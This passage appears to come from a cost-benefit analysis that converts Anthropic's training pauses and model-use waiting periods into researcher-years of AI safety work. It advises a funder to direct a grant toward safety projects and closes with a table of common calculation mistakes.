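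*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two views are compatible, because a company can lose much of its lead in six weeks while the date when someone builds a dangerous model hardly changes. A commenter on the post asked whether Anthropic might have planned to spend those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the delay set the company back less than Amodei suggests.

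Restricting the use of new models seems to slow progress more. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. Lifland estimates that continuing this policy would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay AI that far surpasses people by about four months. The wait applies to every new model, so the delays add up, but research carries on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

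To compare a delay with a grant, a funder can convert both into years of safety research. Suppose 2,000 people work on AI safety. A delay of two to three days gives them 11 to 16 more researcher-years before dangerous capabilities arrive. Moving 100 people into safety for a year adds at most 100 researcher-years, and fewer if they need time to learn the job. On these figures, Anthropic's staff moves matter much more than its training delay. A 14-day wait would add about 77 researcher-years if it postponed automated research by the full 14 days. Time gained just before dangerous models arrive may be worth more, because researchers can then study models closer to the dangerous ones.

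The charity is too small to affect the pace much. Putting all 100 researcher-years into ordinary software research would bring progress forward by about ten minutes, and 2,000 safety researchers would together lose roughly two weeks of one person's work. Spending the grant on safety would add 100 researcher-years of safety work. A funder with this aim should therefore give the whole grant to safety, and needn't reject a good project because it might speed up AI a little. All three fields have safety projects, such as monitoring models, securing chips and testing how robots fail. If the forecast for 2027 is right, the funder should choose projects that can deliver within a year, which rules out most new chips.

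### Common mistakes and when to recalculate

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Counting the same loss twice | Someone lowers the returns to chips from 5 to 3 because people are only 60 percent of the effort, then multiplies by 60 percent as well |
| Mixing two populations | The returns come from a count of everyone who publishes, and the headcount from a few laboratories |
| Paying for people without compute | New researchers spend weeks waiting to run their first experiment |
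| Leaving the horizon open | Two people defend different splits and turn out to be counting benefits to different years |
| Taking credit for work that would have happened anyway | The researchers had another offer to do the same project |
| Trusting the decimals | The largest share goes to another field when one assumed number doubles |

The funder should repeat the calculation when new evidence changes an input enough to alter the ranking. Over three years, chips overtake software if their lead time falls below about 20 months, and robotics overtakes software if people supply less than about 26 percent of the effort in software research. That 26 percent is already at the low end of the range for Anthropic, so new figures on how laboratories divide their research spending would be a good reason to recalculate. So would a reliable count of software researchers, a robot maker's results from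 thousands of paying customers, or an estimate that AI has made research more than three times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range.
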